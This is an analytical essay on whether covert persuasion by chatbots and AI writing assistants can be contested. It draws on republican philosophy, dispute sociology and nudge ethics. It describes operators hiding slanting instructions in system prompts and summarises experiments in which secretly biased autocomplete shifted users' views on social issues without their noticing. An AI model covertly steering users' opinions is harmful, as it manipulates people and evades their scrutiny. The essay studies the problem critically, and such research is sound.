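# Unnoticed persuasion by conversational AI and the conditions for contesting it

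## What it takes to contest an influence

Contestability is the ongoing ability to challenge a decision or an influence before someone who must answer the challenge and can change what they did. One school of political philosophy treats it as a central test of legitimate power. On this view, people may live under laws they never chose as long as they can keep holding the lawmakers to account. Philosophers developed the test for governments, but the question also arises with chatbots, because people now ask them about politics, money and health, and the answers can persuade. Persuasion here means changing what people believe, value or choose through communication, whether openly or not, so someone has to notice it before anyone can challenge it.

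Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. She gets a letter with a date, the bank's name and perhaps a line of explanation. She may never learn the real reason, since the bank's scoring formula may be secret. But she knows that she was refused, when it happened and where to send a complaint.

Suppose next that a man talks to a chatbot most days for a year. He asks about the news, a planned tax on second homes, and pension funds. Over many exchanges the answers tend to favour one side, perhaps by giving its arguments first and in warmer words. No single answer is false, and most would seem fair to a friend if he showed them. By the end of the year he thinks a little better of the tax than he otherwise would have, and so do some of the many other people who asked. He can't say on which day this happened or who did it. He has no letter, and he can't compare himself with the man he would have been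 without the chatbot. This kind of influence is diffuse, meaning that it consists of many small effects on many people, with no single decision to point to.

Both cases are invented. The second relies on how chatbots work but assumes nothing about how far any real chatbot leans. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write answers piece by piece. Its developer usually trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The company that offers the chatbot, called the operator, can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. A lean can enter at any of these points. An operator may deliberately write one into the system prompt. One may also come from the training text or the ratings without anyone intending it,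 and then even the developer may not know about it.

### Freedom as non-domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton and the Australian National University, has done the most to explain why the power to object matters so much. *Sommario per punti* (Pettit, 2000), a point-by-point summary of his book *Republicanism*, equates freedom with non-domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected. A master who leaves his slave alone therefore still dominates him, because he could interfere whenever he liked. It also follows that a law can interfere with people without dominating them, if something reliably holds the lawmakers to those people's interests and ideas.

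Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's view that a choice is free when every option is an open door. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, the person walking through depends on the doorkeeper's permission, and therefore on someone else's will.

According to the same chapter, someone can hinder a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty that replaces it with a worse one, or misrepresenting it. Misrepresentation includes both deception and manipulation of how a person perceives or understands the option. A chatbot rarely removes options but routinely describes them, so misrepresentation is the hindrance that could apply to it. Whether a slight lean goes that far is arguable, since a selective answer misleads only if it leaves the user with a wrong picture. An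 accidental lean fits the theory even less well, because domination requires an agent in control. The theory better fits the operator's standing power to tilt the answers at will, which exists whether or not the operator uses it.

### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, explains how people subject to a large power, in this case the state, could keep it from being arbitrary. He sees democracy as a way of making sure that government acts on public reasons, meaning considerations that everyone in the society accepts as relevant to common decisions, whereas the more familiar view is that democracy lets a people express its collective will. Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, gives examples of public reasons. General prosperity is one, and so is a reasonable complaint that a plan will make life hard for people in rural areas.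 The bare fact that a measure would give one section of the population an advantage over the rest is not a public reason.

A government can fail this standard by overlooking a policy that public reasons support, which is a false negative. Elections guard against this because candidates compete to find and propose such policies. In this role, the people act as the author of the laws. A government can also adopt a policy that serves only a faction and present it as serving everyone, which is a false positive. Elections guard poorly against this because the faction may be the majority, or a group of insiders who, as Pettit notes, can hide what happens inside government. The remedy is contestation, in which the people act as an editor. Individuals and groups challenge a decision before an impartial body, with some prospect of changing it.

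A newspaper editor can have a lot of control without open conflict. When she lets an article through unchanged, she still shares responsibility for it because she could have stopped it. Pettit calls this virtual control. The editor has inhibitory control when writers anticipate her reaction and correct themselves in advance, and interventional control when she rejects or amends a piece. Citizens likewise have all three kinds of control over a government they can contest. Editors also issue guidelines to save themselves trouble later, and Pettit similarly treats constitutional limits as proactive contestation.

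The theory is based on whether people can continue to challenge power, rather than on whether that power had a pure source. One reason Pettit gives is that legislators, officials and judges keep some discretion however many constraints a constitution imposes, and no initial act of consent can cover how they will use it. In *Sommario per punti*, Pettit concludes that government action need not be the product of the popular will, as long as it can survive the challenges people bring.

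The popular will may also be incoherent. Pettit shows this with three voters and three propositions, which can be illustrated by a town voting on a flood wall. The first voter thinks that the river floods often but denies that this would justify a wall, and votes against one. The second thinks that frequent flooding would justify a wall but that the river seldom floods, and also votes against. The third accepts both claims and votes for the wall. Each voter is consistent, but the town holds by two to one that the river floods often, that frequent flooding would justify a wall, and that it should not build one. A people ruling by referendum could therefore make decisions with no rationale to argue against, and would then be, in Pettit's words, "as capricious as the wind and the weather". He concludes that elected representatives should govern, since they can at least explain their decisions.

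These arguments are about laws, and applying them to one person's opinions is a further step, though a natural one. Everybody's opinions come from parents, teachers, newspapers and friends, so a rule that accepted only opinions free of other people's influence would leave nobody with any. If the legitimacy of an influence depends on whether people can keep challenging it, then the man with the chatbot has a complaint if he could never have questioned how it shaped his view of the tax, not merely because it did so.

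Contestation makes its own demands. Pettit names three preconditions:

- The society has a stock of reasons that everyone recognises as relevant.
- It is generally clear what the government is doing and how it claims to justify it, for instance because decision-makers must put their reasons on record.
- People trust the forums that hear challenges to uphold the good ones and reject the bad.

The earlier summary of *Republicanism* adds that the channels must be open to people from every part of the community, and that a challenge must get an adequate hearing, though the outcome need not be popular. The refused loan comes reasonably close to meeting the second precondition, at least where the bank gives a reason, but the leaning chatbot does not. If the lean is accidental, nobody decided on it, so there are no reasons to put on record.

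*Freedom and Political Form* (Axtmann, 2019) criticises the editorial picture of democracy. It argues that Pettit, following Roman and English republicans who feared the common people, has removed from democratic theory the idea of the people as an actor that can transform things. Pettit (2024), in a handout for a forum of the Royal Society of New South Wales, continues to defend a system with many centres of power and many channels of control besides elections. If Axtmann is right that Pettit's citizens mostly react, then anything that keeps things out of their sight takes away most of their power.

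### From governments to firms

Pettit distinguishes public domination by the state, which democracy exists to prevent, from private domination by employers, husbands or creditors, which the state should protect people from. On this view, domination by a technology company would be private, like domination by an employer.

Aytac (2022), in *Digital Domination*, proposes sorting cases by what the power affects. A private party that can interfere arbitrarily with the choices people make as citizens, such as what to say in public or how to take part in a political argument, exercises what Aytac calls quasi-public domination. Lobbying a government differs because it affects citizens indirectly. Aytac compares a lobbyist to someone who persuades a slave's master to treat the slave worse, and a quasi-public dominator to someone who becomes a second master. The distinction matters because citizens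 keep the state in check through contestation, so a firm with power over contestation weakens the state that is supposed to restrain it.

Aytac argues that social media companies have this power in two forms. They remove posts and suspend accounts under rules that they interpret themselves. They also rank what each user sees, and ranking that rewards outrage makes it harder to argue calmly with opponents, which narrows users' choice of how to engage with other citizens. Aytac concedes that the evidence on polarisation is mixed and that the claim about ranking may hold only for some users.

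Aytac argues that users lose too much by leaving a platform, because its value comes from how many other people use it and a few firms have nearly all the users. Aytac also argues that even if social media gave ordinary people more of a voice than they ever had, the firms can still have power over them, just as a loan widens a debtor's options but leaves the creditor with power over him. Legal regulation helps less than it might because the rules use vague terms such as "hate speech" and leave the firms to apply them. The firms also have their own appeal bodies, but can abolish them whenever they want.

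Aytac does not discuss chatbots, and two parts of the argument are weaker when applied to them. A chatbot is useful even to a person whose friends all use another one, so switching should be easier than leaving a social network. More seriously, Aytac holds that a slanted newspaper may damage political equality without dominating its readers, because it has no direct power over what they say or do. A slanted chatbot looks more like the newspaper than like a moderator who deletes posts.

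The resemblance is limited, though, because a newspaper's rivals can read the slant it prints for everyone and complain about it, while a chatbot gives each answer to one person. The ability to switch chatbots also protects users only if they have a reason to switch, and a lean they don't notice gives them none. So there is a case for applying the contestability test to chatbot firms even without Aytac's claim about monopoly, because a firm may have power over how citizens understand their options that neither its customers nor its competitors are well placed to see.

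The part of Aytac's argument that applies best to conversational AI is the response to critics who might say that each interference is trivial. Aytac borrows the idea of micro-domination from other republican writers and gives the example of Facebook removing photographs of breastfeeding under its nudity rules. Each removal is an annoyance, but thousands of them may strengthen old norms about where women may show their bodies. A slight lean in an AI's answers may likewise be trivial in one conversation but matter across many, and no single user's experience would reveal the combined effect.

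### Naming, blaming, claiming

Sociologists of law have studied what has to happen before anyone reaches a forum. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) starts with people who live downwind of a nuclear test site. Some of those who have developed cancer because of the site do not know they are ill. Their illness is an unperceived injurious experience, and it cannot lead to a dispute until they perceive it.

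*Naming* is that first transformation, in which a person says to herself that a particular experience has harmed her. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Once they stopped accepting this as normal, asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation. *Blaming* turns the injury into a grievance. The worker holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible and believes that something might be done about it. A complaint about the weather is not a grievance, because nobody is at fault. *Claiming* means taking the grievance to the responsible party and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses, offers less or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

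Most injuries drop out early in the process of becoming disputes, according to the article, and the level of disputing in a society may depend more on what people first perceive as an injury than on their later decisions. Other researchers' surveys support this framework, but it doesn't estimate how often any particular kind of harm drops out. Cheaper courts and free lawyers help those who have already turned an experience into a dispute. If the better-off are also better at naming their injuries, such reforms can widen the gap they were supposed to close.

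The woman with the refused loan has an easy start because she has perceived a setback and knows whom to write to. Naming can fail even with loans, as when house buyers sign unfair contracts without realising it, but Felstiner and colleagues point out that a researcher could identify those victims by reading the documents. The man with the chatbot has trouble at every step. He has not perceived anything, and the later difficulties arise only if he does. He would then have to decide whether to blame the developer, the operator or the text of the internet. Even then, he would have little reason to press the claim, because his own loss is tiny. Pettit observes in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that a few people with a lot to lose organise more effectively than many people with a little to gain. By the same logic, a harm spread thinly over millions is likely to have no lobby.

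### The visibility precondition

The claim that an influence can be contested only if someone able to object can find out about it may be called the visibility precondition. It comes from joining the sociology to the philosophy:

1. A power to influence people is legitimate only if somebody can effectively challenge its use on their behalf or their own.
2. Nobody can challenge an influence without a grievance about it, that is, a belief that it did some wrong and that somebody is answerable.
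3. Nobody can form a grievance about an influence without being able to find out that it is or may be present.
4. So if nobody able to object can find out about an influence, nobody can challenge it.
5. So a power to exert influence in that way is not legitimate, even if its results happen to be good.

The fourth line states the precondition and follows from the second and third. The fifth also depends on the first, so a reader who rejects Pettit's view of legitimacy, or its extension to firms, can accept the precondition without accepting the fifth. The argument uses "can" throughout because contestability is a standing possibility. It does not require anyone to notice every influence, let alone every user to do so. Critics dispute how much has to be visible and to whom, and the second premise assumes that the influence has left people's sense of what counts as a wrong intact.

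Pettit's three forms of editorial control further support the argument. Virtual control treats people's silence as a kind of assent because they could have objected, but silence about something nobody could have discovered is no evidence of assent. Inhibitory control works because the powerful fear a reaction, and an operator who is sure that nobody will discover a slant has no reaction to fear. Proactive contestation supports the argument less directly, because a rule against secret political instructions in system prompts could bind operators before anyone had caught one using them. But such a rule still depends on someone first knowing that the practice is possible and someone later being able to detect a breach.

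Pettit wrote early on, in *Sommario per punti*, that domination tends to be common knowledge. Everyone knows that the slave is dominated, and everyone knows that everyone knows. The main exception he allowed was covert manipulation. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, and philosophers disagree on whether it has to be hidden. An accidental lean in an AI's answers may not count as manipulation, but it also goes unnoticed, which is why Pettit needed the exception.

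Researchers can change people's answers by asking the question. Felstiner and colleagues warn that if researchers ask shipyard workers about their breathing, some will start to perceive an illness they had not noticed before. People asked whether a chatbot has swayed them will likewise begin to look for signs of it. The article also describes a way around this problem. If 30 per cent of people exposed to a given dose of radiation develop cancer, and only 10 per cent of an exposed group know that they are ill, then about 20 per cent are ill without knowing it. Comparing groups in this way can reveal an injury that none of the victims has recognised, without identifying them individually.

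## What has to be visible, and to whom

Finding out about an influence can mean learning that it exists, whose it is, which way it pushes, that it worked on you, or what you would have thought without it. You can know that it worked without knowing what you would otherwise have thought. For example, a user could learn for certain that a chatbot had changed her mind about a tax and still not know whether she would have opposed it or never formed a view without the chatbot.

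The table applies the five to the refused loan, to a chatbot's unintended lean, and to an invented case between the two. In the invented case, a woman asks a chatbot which tent to buy, and it lists one maker's tent first because the maker paid the operator.

| What a person might see | Refused loan | Sponsored recommendation | Unintended lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the influence exists | Yes, from the letter | Only if a label or a leak reveals the payment | Not from one answer; perhaps from comparing many |
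| Whose it is | The bank's | The tent maker's and the operator's, once she knows of the payment | Nobody intended it, though the developer or operator could reduce it |
| Which way it pushes | Against her | Towards the maker's tent | Not from one answer; perhaps from comparing many |
| That it worked on this person | Yes, she has no loan | Hard to tell, since she might have bought that tent anyway | No, though comparing groups could show an average effect |
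| What this person would have had or thought without it | The loan, though a fairer formula might also have refused her | Partly, if she can find an unsponsored list | No |

The tent buyer could complain as soon as she knew about the payment, even if she would have bought the same tent anyway. Her complaint would be that the operator sold its advice without telling her, which is true whatever she bought. Only a claim for compensation for a bad tent would require her to show that the payment changed her choice. The bottom two rows therefore affect what a person can ask for, but a challenge can begin without them.

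People can rarely fill in those two rows themselves. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) retells an old example in which people buying a new car readily add an expensive radio, though they would never spend that much if the dealer offered them the same radio a day later. Once someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent, which they can do because it is easy to imagine the same offer on another day. The man with the chatbot can't make a similar comparison because he has no other version of his year to compare with the one he lived.

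### Types and instances

The philosopher Bovens was writing about nudges, an idea that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. In their standard example, a school cafeteria puts the healthy food first in the line, and more students take it.

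To find out what makes this acceptable, Bovens compares it with a government that tries to reduce obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. Suppose the government also announces that it will use subliminal images against social problems. The public then knows what type of influence is in use, which Bovens calls type interference transparency. But no viewer could notice a particular picture without special equipment, so the public lacks token interference transparency, or more plainly, instance transparency. Voters who accepted the announcement would be giving the government open-ended permission, which it could later use to splice in advertisements for itself before an election.

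Bovens requires only that instance transparency exist in principle, meaning that a watchful person could recognise each nudge, work out the intention behind it and raise the alarm if the government had gone too far. He does not ask the cafeteria to put up a sign explaining its shelves, because he thinks nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them and a sign might spoil the effect.

A general warning that a chatbot may be biased gives users type transparency at most, since it doesn't tell them which answers lean or in which direction. Instance transparency is harder to apply to a lean than to a picture of a carrot in a film, because a given frame either contains the picture or doesn't, whereas a lean is a tendency across many answers. An even-handed system would present the case for a tax first about half the time, so even a very watchful user couldn't tell from one such answer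 whether the system leans. The pattern across answers therefore has to be visible, and a general warning is not specific enough to show it.

### Visible to whom

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, call a nudge transparent if the person being nudged could reasonably be expected to grasp both its intention and its means as a result of the nudge itself. In *Notes on the Limits of Nudge Ethics Manipulation*, Hansen later added the architect, or whoever set up the nudge, to what the person should be able to grasp. The architect and the intention correspond roughly to the second and third rows of the table, and anyone who has grasped the means already knows that an influence exists.

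The best-known transparent nudge is a picture of a fly in a urinal. Men see it, aim at it and understand why it is there. Hansen and Jespersen point out that the fly works because people notice it, so they think Bovens overstates the conflict between transparency and effectiveness. Their non-transparent examples include smaller plates in a cafeteria, stripes on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago that make drivers feel they are speeding up before a dangerous curve, and a doctor's clever wording of the risks of a treatment.

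*Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen 2019) sorts nudges by when people notice them. A shopper sees a traffic-light label on food before it affects her choice. A driver brakes for a pothole painted on the road and realises only afterwards that it was fake. But a patient who hears a surgeon give the survival rate rather than the death rate will typically never notice that the choice of figure affected the decision. A chatbot that favours one side most resembles the surgeon, because it too influences people through the wording of information they asked for. The paper cites experiments by Robin LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir in which such framing still swayed people who had been prompted to think carefully. If that holds for chatbots, telling users to read answers critically will not reliably help them notice the bias.

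The same nudge can be visible to one observer and hidden from another. Bovens treats the cafeteria line as visible to anyone watchful, while Ivanković and Engelen list it among the nudges that most people do not detect. These judgements are compatible because Bovens has in mind someone who is looking for a nudge, and Ivanković and Engelen have in mind someone who is not. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) proposes a standard between the two, based on what a watchful person could detect and understand "with not unreasonable effort". A nudge that could be detected only in a laboratory would fail this standard, but people can still disagree about how much effort is reasonable, especially when the evidence is scattered over thousands of other people's conversations.

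It is also harder to say whose influence an unintended lean is, and it is more useful to ask who could change it than who intended it. Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge covers any aspect of how a choice is presented, including accidental ones. Hansen and Jespersen reserve the word for deliberate attempts, because they think nobody can be responsible for an influence without intending it. But they add that once a designer learns that some subtle feature of a setting affects people, she either takes account of the effect or knowingly neglects it. By the same reasoning, an operator that learns its chatbot leans and leaves it alone has made a decision it can be asked to justify.

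### The publicity principle

Thaler and Sunstein test nudges against the publicity principle, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public to its own citizens. They argue that a government that breaks this rule treats its citizens as tools, much as a liar does, and risks embarrassment if the policy comes out. They recommend the principle to private organisations as well as governments.

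The test works well against a secret instruction in a system prompt. An operator can ask whether it would publicly defend an instruction to favour one side on the second-homes tax. If it would not, the instruction fails the test, even if no user has discovered it.

But the operator is then judging its own case. The principle requires only that the operator be willing to defend the instruction, not that it tell anyone the instruction exists. An operator who sincerely believed in the tax, and would gladly say so if asked, could pass the test while keeping quiet. Hansen and Jespersen similarly object that the principle is compatible with straightforward paternalism. The test also does not cover an accidental lean, because nobody chose it as a policy.

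Thaler and Sunstein themselves seem to find the principle too weak. They reject subliminal advertising even if the advertiser announces it beforehand, because people cannot see it and so cannot monitor it. Hansen and Jespersen reply that this stronger demand would also rule out influences that Thaler and Sunstein approve of, such as the stripes on Lake Shore Drive. One way out is to let someone other than the driver monitor them, since anyone can stand by the road and look at the stripes, even though a driver may not notice them working.

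### Must manipulation be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes their explanation that an influence is hidden when the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. An influence that the target could easily discover would therefore not count as manipulation.

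Klenk rejects the view that manipulation is hidden by definition, but grants that it solves the problem of distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. If someone sees an influence for what it is and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion.

Klenk's main counterexample is the guilt trip. A mother sighs to her son that she will be alone at Christmas again. He may know exactly what she is doing and still cancel his holiday. An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulation, as when a patient pays no attention to what a nurse does during an operation. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it helps the other person see reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* renames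 this the indifference view because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

An accidental lean probably falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition, even though users don't notice it, because nobody is targeting anyone's weaknesses. Klenk's approach is more likely to include it. His *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* separates accidental from non-accidental influence, and mentions recommender systems and generative AI in that discussion. On the indifference view, a lean might count as manipulation if it results from a developer training a chatbot to give answers that users rate highly, whether or not those answers help users weigh the reasons.

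The visibility precondition applies whether or not the influence is manipulation, so we can accept it without settling this dispute. The dispute does affect how much visibility achieves. If Susser and colleagues are right, a person who sees through a manipulation is, strictly speaking, no longer being manipulated. But if Klenk is right, as the guilt trip suggests, that person can still have a complaint about the influence.

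An operator might state on its home page that its chatbot favours one party, and everyone could then see the influence. But if the operator ignored all complaints and no one could make it change anything, users would be like Pettit's slave, who knows that he has a master. So visibility may be necessary for contestation without making the influence legitimate.

### Three objections

Someone might object that people don't notice most of what influences them, and that most of it is harmless. Shops have to put their goods in some order, and Thaler and Sunstein argue that no design is neutral. Ivanković and Engelen add that people have good reason to welcome some unnoticed nudges, because nobody has enough attention to think every choice through. They would allow fake potholes before a dangerous bend without telling drivers, since lives are at stake.

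This objection would count against a rule that unnoticed influence is wrong, but the precondition concerns only what a challenge requires. The further premise about legitimacy concerns power, such as an operator's ability to adjust what millions of people read. A friend's tone of voice does not raise the same worry. Also, nobody can establish that an influence is harmless unless someone can find it. The objection does show that there is no case for making every influence visible. For example, it hardly matters if nobody can prove that a chatbot has a slight bias toward semicolons.

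A defender of Pettit might make a different objection, that contestability requires only the possibility of notice. Pettit says much the same about individuals. As Girard (2013) explains in *Instituer l'espace de la contestation*, Pettit holds that people are autonomous because they can test their beliefs and desires, however those arose and whether or not they ever do so. Girard finds this surprising, since we would not call someone autonomous who had good reasons to revise his beliefs, could do so, and never did. He suggests reading Pettit as saying that autonomy is the ability itself, though people could not develop it without sometimes using it.

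Possible notice can be enough to meet the precondition, provided people have a real chance of noticing. Ivanković and Engelen say people tend to notice a nudge when it pushes against a strong, settled preference, which makes something feel wrong, or when they already know the technique from elsewhere. Neither condition helps much against a slight lean on an unfamiliar subject. The man with the chatbot had no settled view of the second-homes tax, so nothing in the answers would have felt wrong to him. Users with firm opinions might notice sooner, but they are probably also harder to persuade. And if nobody has ever detected a certain kind of lean, it is hard to know whether people can.

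People can sometimes protect themselves from influence they haven't noticed. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge even if it isn't transparent. For instance, a user who checks every political answer against two newspapers may offset a slant she has never detected. But this protects only her, since the chatbot still gives everyone else the same answers and nobody has had to justify them.

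A third objection is that users don't need to notice anything because somebody else can notice for them. Bovens finds this insufficient. He has no doubt that watchdogs with sophisticated equipment would monitor a government that used subliminal images, but he thinks it matters that people could also decide to be watchful themselves. A majority may give the government permission to nudge, and he thinks each person in the minority who dislikes this should be able to unmask the nudge without relying on anyone else.

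Ivanković and Engelen share the worry and add others. When only experts can spot an influence, everyone else depends on how well the experts explain it. The experts might also reveal more nudges than people could keep track of. But they argue that training every citizen to detect every nudge would be just as unrealistic. They would rather give people a basic education in how nudges work and a public register of the ones governments use, so that people can look into those they care about. A register for chatbots could list deliberate instructions, but it could include an unintended lean only after someone had measured it.

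For that kind of lean, the objection is largely right. Bovens wants every watchful person to be able to unmask each instance, but no user can do this when the evidence lies in a pattern across many answers. Someone has to put many matched questions to the system or compare groups of users, much as in Felstiner and colleagues' radiation example. Either method can reveal the first three things in the table, but not how far any one user has moved. Bovens's concern about minorities then applies to who does the testing. A single official watchdog may overlook a lean it shares, so people who distrust it need to be able to rerun the test or ask someone else to.

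The most defensible version of the precondition takes something from each objection. Suppose one party could change an influence that reaches many people. Nobody can effectively challenge that influence unless someone can find out, with reasonable effort, that it exists and who could change it. That person must be willing to object, and the party must be unable to silence them. If the complaint is that the influence favours one side, the objector must also be able to find out which side. The objector doesn't have to be one of the people influenced, or to prove that the influence worked on anyone in particular. But the challenge counts as the influenced people's own only if they can learn what the objector found and have someone they trust check it.

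## Influence through writing suggestions and factual summaries

An autocomplete tool predicts how a sentence will continue and shows the prediction at the cursor, where the writer can accept it by pressing a key. Phones have long done this for single words. Tools built on LLMs can suggest whole sentences, which often favor one side when they are about a political question.

Suppose the man with the chatbot writes to his local newspaper about the tax on second homes. He types "I think the tax" and pauses, and the tool suggests "would help young families stay in the villages they grew up in". He had been wondering whether the tax was fair to owners, but now he asks himself whether he agrees with the suggestion. He more or less does, so he accepts it and adds a sentence about his niece, who had to move away. The letter now supports the tax, and its best example comes from his own life. If the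 tool had suggested a sentence about families who inherit a cottage, he might have agreed with that too and written about his uncle instead.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe a similar sequence in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written a short piece on whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. Each writer watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking when suggestions appeared. A suggestion first drew their attention away from planning the next sentence. They then judged whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than finding their own words, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they meant to say. Afterwards they reworded the text or added their own experiences. A suggestion could still influence writers who rejected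 it. One writer who disliked the assistant's praise of social media began arguing against it, so the assistant had still supplied the topic.

The interviewees felt in control because they could delete anything. One argued that rejecting some suggestions showed they had not been influenced. But none of them could choose which ideas the tool suggested. A few recognised a change when they saw the replay. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". The interviewer's questions may have prompted some of these admissions. Still, the replay showed people the order in which their ideas had come up, which few people remember.

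Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it, on average, but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, which fits the interviewees' accounts of stopping to read and judge suggestions. Compared with people who wrote unaided, those whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those whose assistant was favourable wrote more about global connections. Suggestions partly follow what the writer has already typed, so a match between suggestions and essay doesn't show that the suggestions shaped the essay. The difference between the groups is better evidence of influence, because the assistants were assigned at random.

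### Writing as self-persuasion

Changing what people write can also change what they think, and psychologists have several explanations for this. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find it uncomfortable to have written one thing while believing another, so they adjust the belief. Self-perception theory holds that people without a settled opinion infer what they think from what they have said and done, as an observer would. A third explanation, biased scanning, is that writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to recall when someone asks for an opinion. Any of these could apply to a person who writes with an AI's suggestions. In each case the new opinion would feel like the person's own, because it came through their own writing.

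Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the critical one by 0.19 SD, which are small effects by the usual conventions.

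The survey also asked whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Only 10 per cent of the people whose view the assistant supported noticed an imbalance, compared with 30 per cent of those whose view it opposed. However, 34 per cent of the supported group agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20 per cent of the opposed group. People who disagreed with the assistant were therefore more likely to notice the imbalance but less likely to think it had affected them.

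Some participants who denied being influenced may have been right, because the shift of 0.2 SD is an average and many people may not have moved at all. The experiment does show that a group's average opinion can shift while most of its members report no influence.

### Biased suggestions on five more issues

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 participants, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data.

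Dolan (2026) describes the study's design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, which also includes an interview with the study's lead author. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

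People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by getting them to put its views into their own writing. The difference between autocomplete and the list supports this, since both groups saw arguments for the same side. But the autocomplete suggestions also appeared at a different time and continued the writer's own sentences, either of which might have made them more persuasive.

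About 30 per cent of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. This is compatible with an explanation based on writing, because people in the interviews took up an idea after rejecting the sentence that expressed it. It is weaker evidence than the main result, though, because these people chose not to accept anything and so may have differed from the unaided group from the start.

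In the second experiment, researchers largely removed that difficulty by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from one essay. After the writer typed "In my view", the AI completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of participants who received suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of people who wrote without suggestions did not move.

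Hardly anyone would call that suggestion neutral, yet Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions described them as "reasonable and balanced". According to Dolan, most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The three-quarters figure may overstate how many people failed to notice the slant, because the question combines reasonableness and balance. Someone who found an argument reasonable but knew it was one-sided could still tick "agree".

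In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected them to protect people and similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Because the sample was spread over several groups, the experiment might have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of the large one the researchers had hoped for.

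The warned participants knew the influence existed, so they could have complained about it. But they seem to have been unable to correct for it, perhaps because they still didn't know what they would have written without the suggestions. The lead author told Dolan that people may need a warning each time a biased suggestion appears. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so they don't show whether the shift fades or builds up with repeated use.

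### Why introspection is a poor detector

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked why they chose something, people often give a reason that would sound plausible for anybody. In one of the studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, almost all said it had not.

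Later experiments on choice blindness tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice for another. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) did this with opinions. People in Sweden marked how far they agreed with various moral statements on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. As they turned the page, a hidden patch of glue pulled away a strip of paper and exposed different wording underneath, which reversed the meaning of two statements. The marks stayed where they were, so a person who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

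Autocomplete differs from this trick because the writer sees the words appear and decides to keep them. But the survey shows that people can defend an opinion fluently without knowing where it came from. The man could sincerely explain his support for the tax by talking about his niece, but he couldn't tell from that explanation whether he would have thought of her if the tool had suggested a different sentence.

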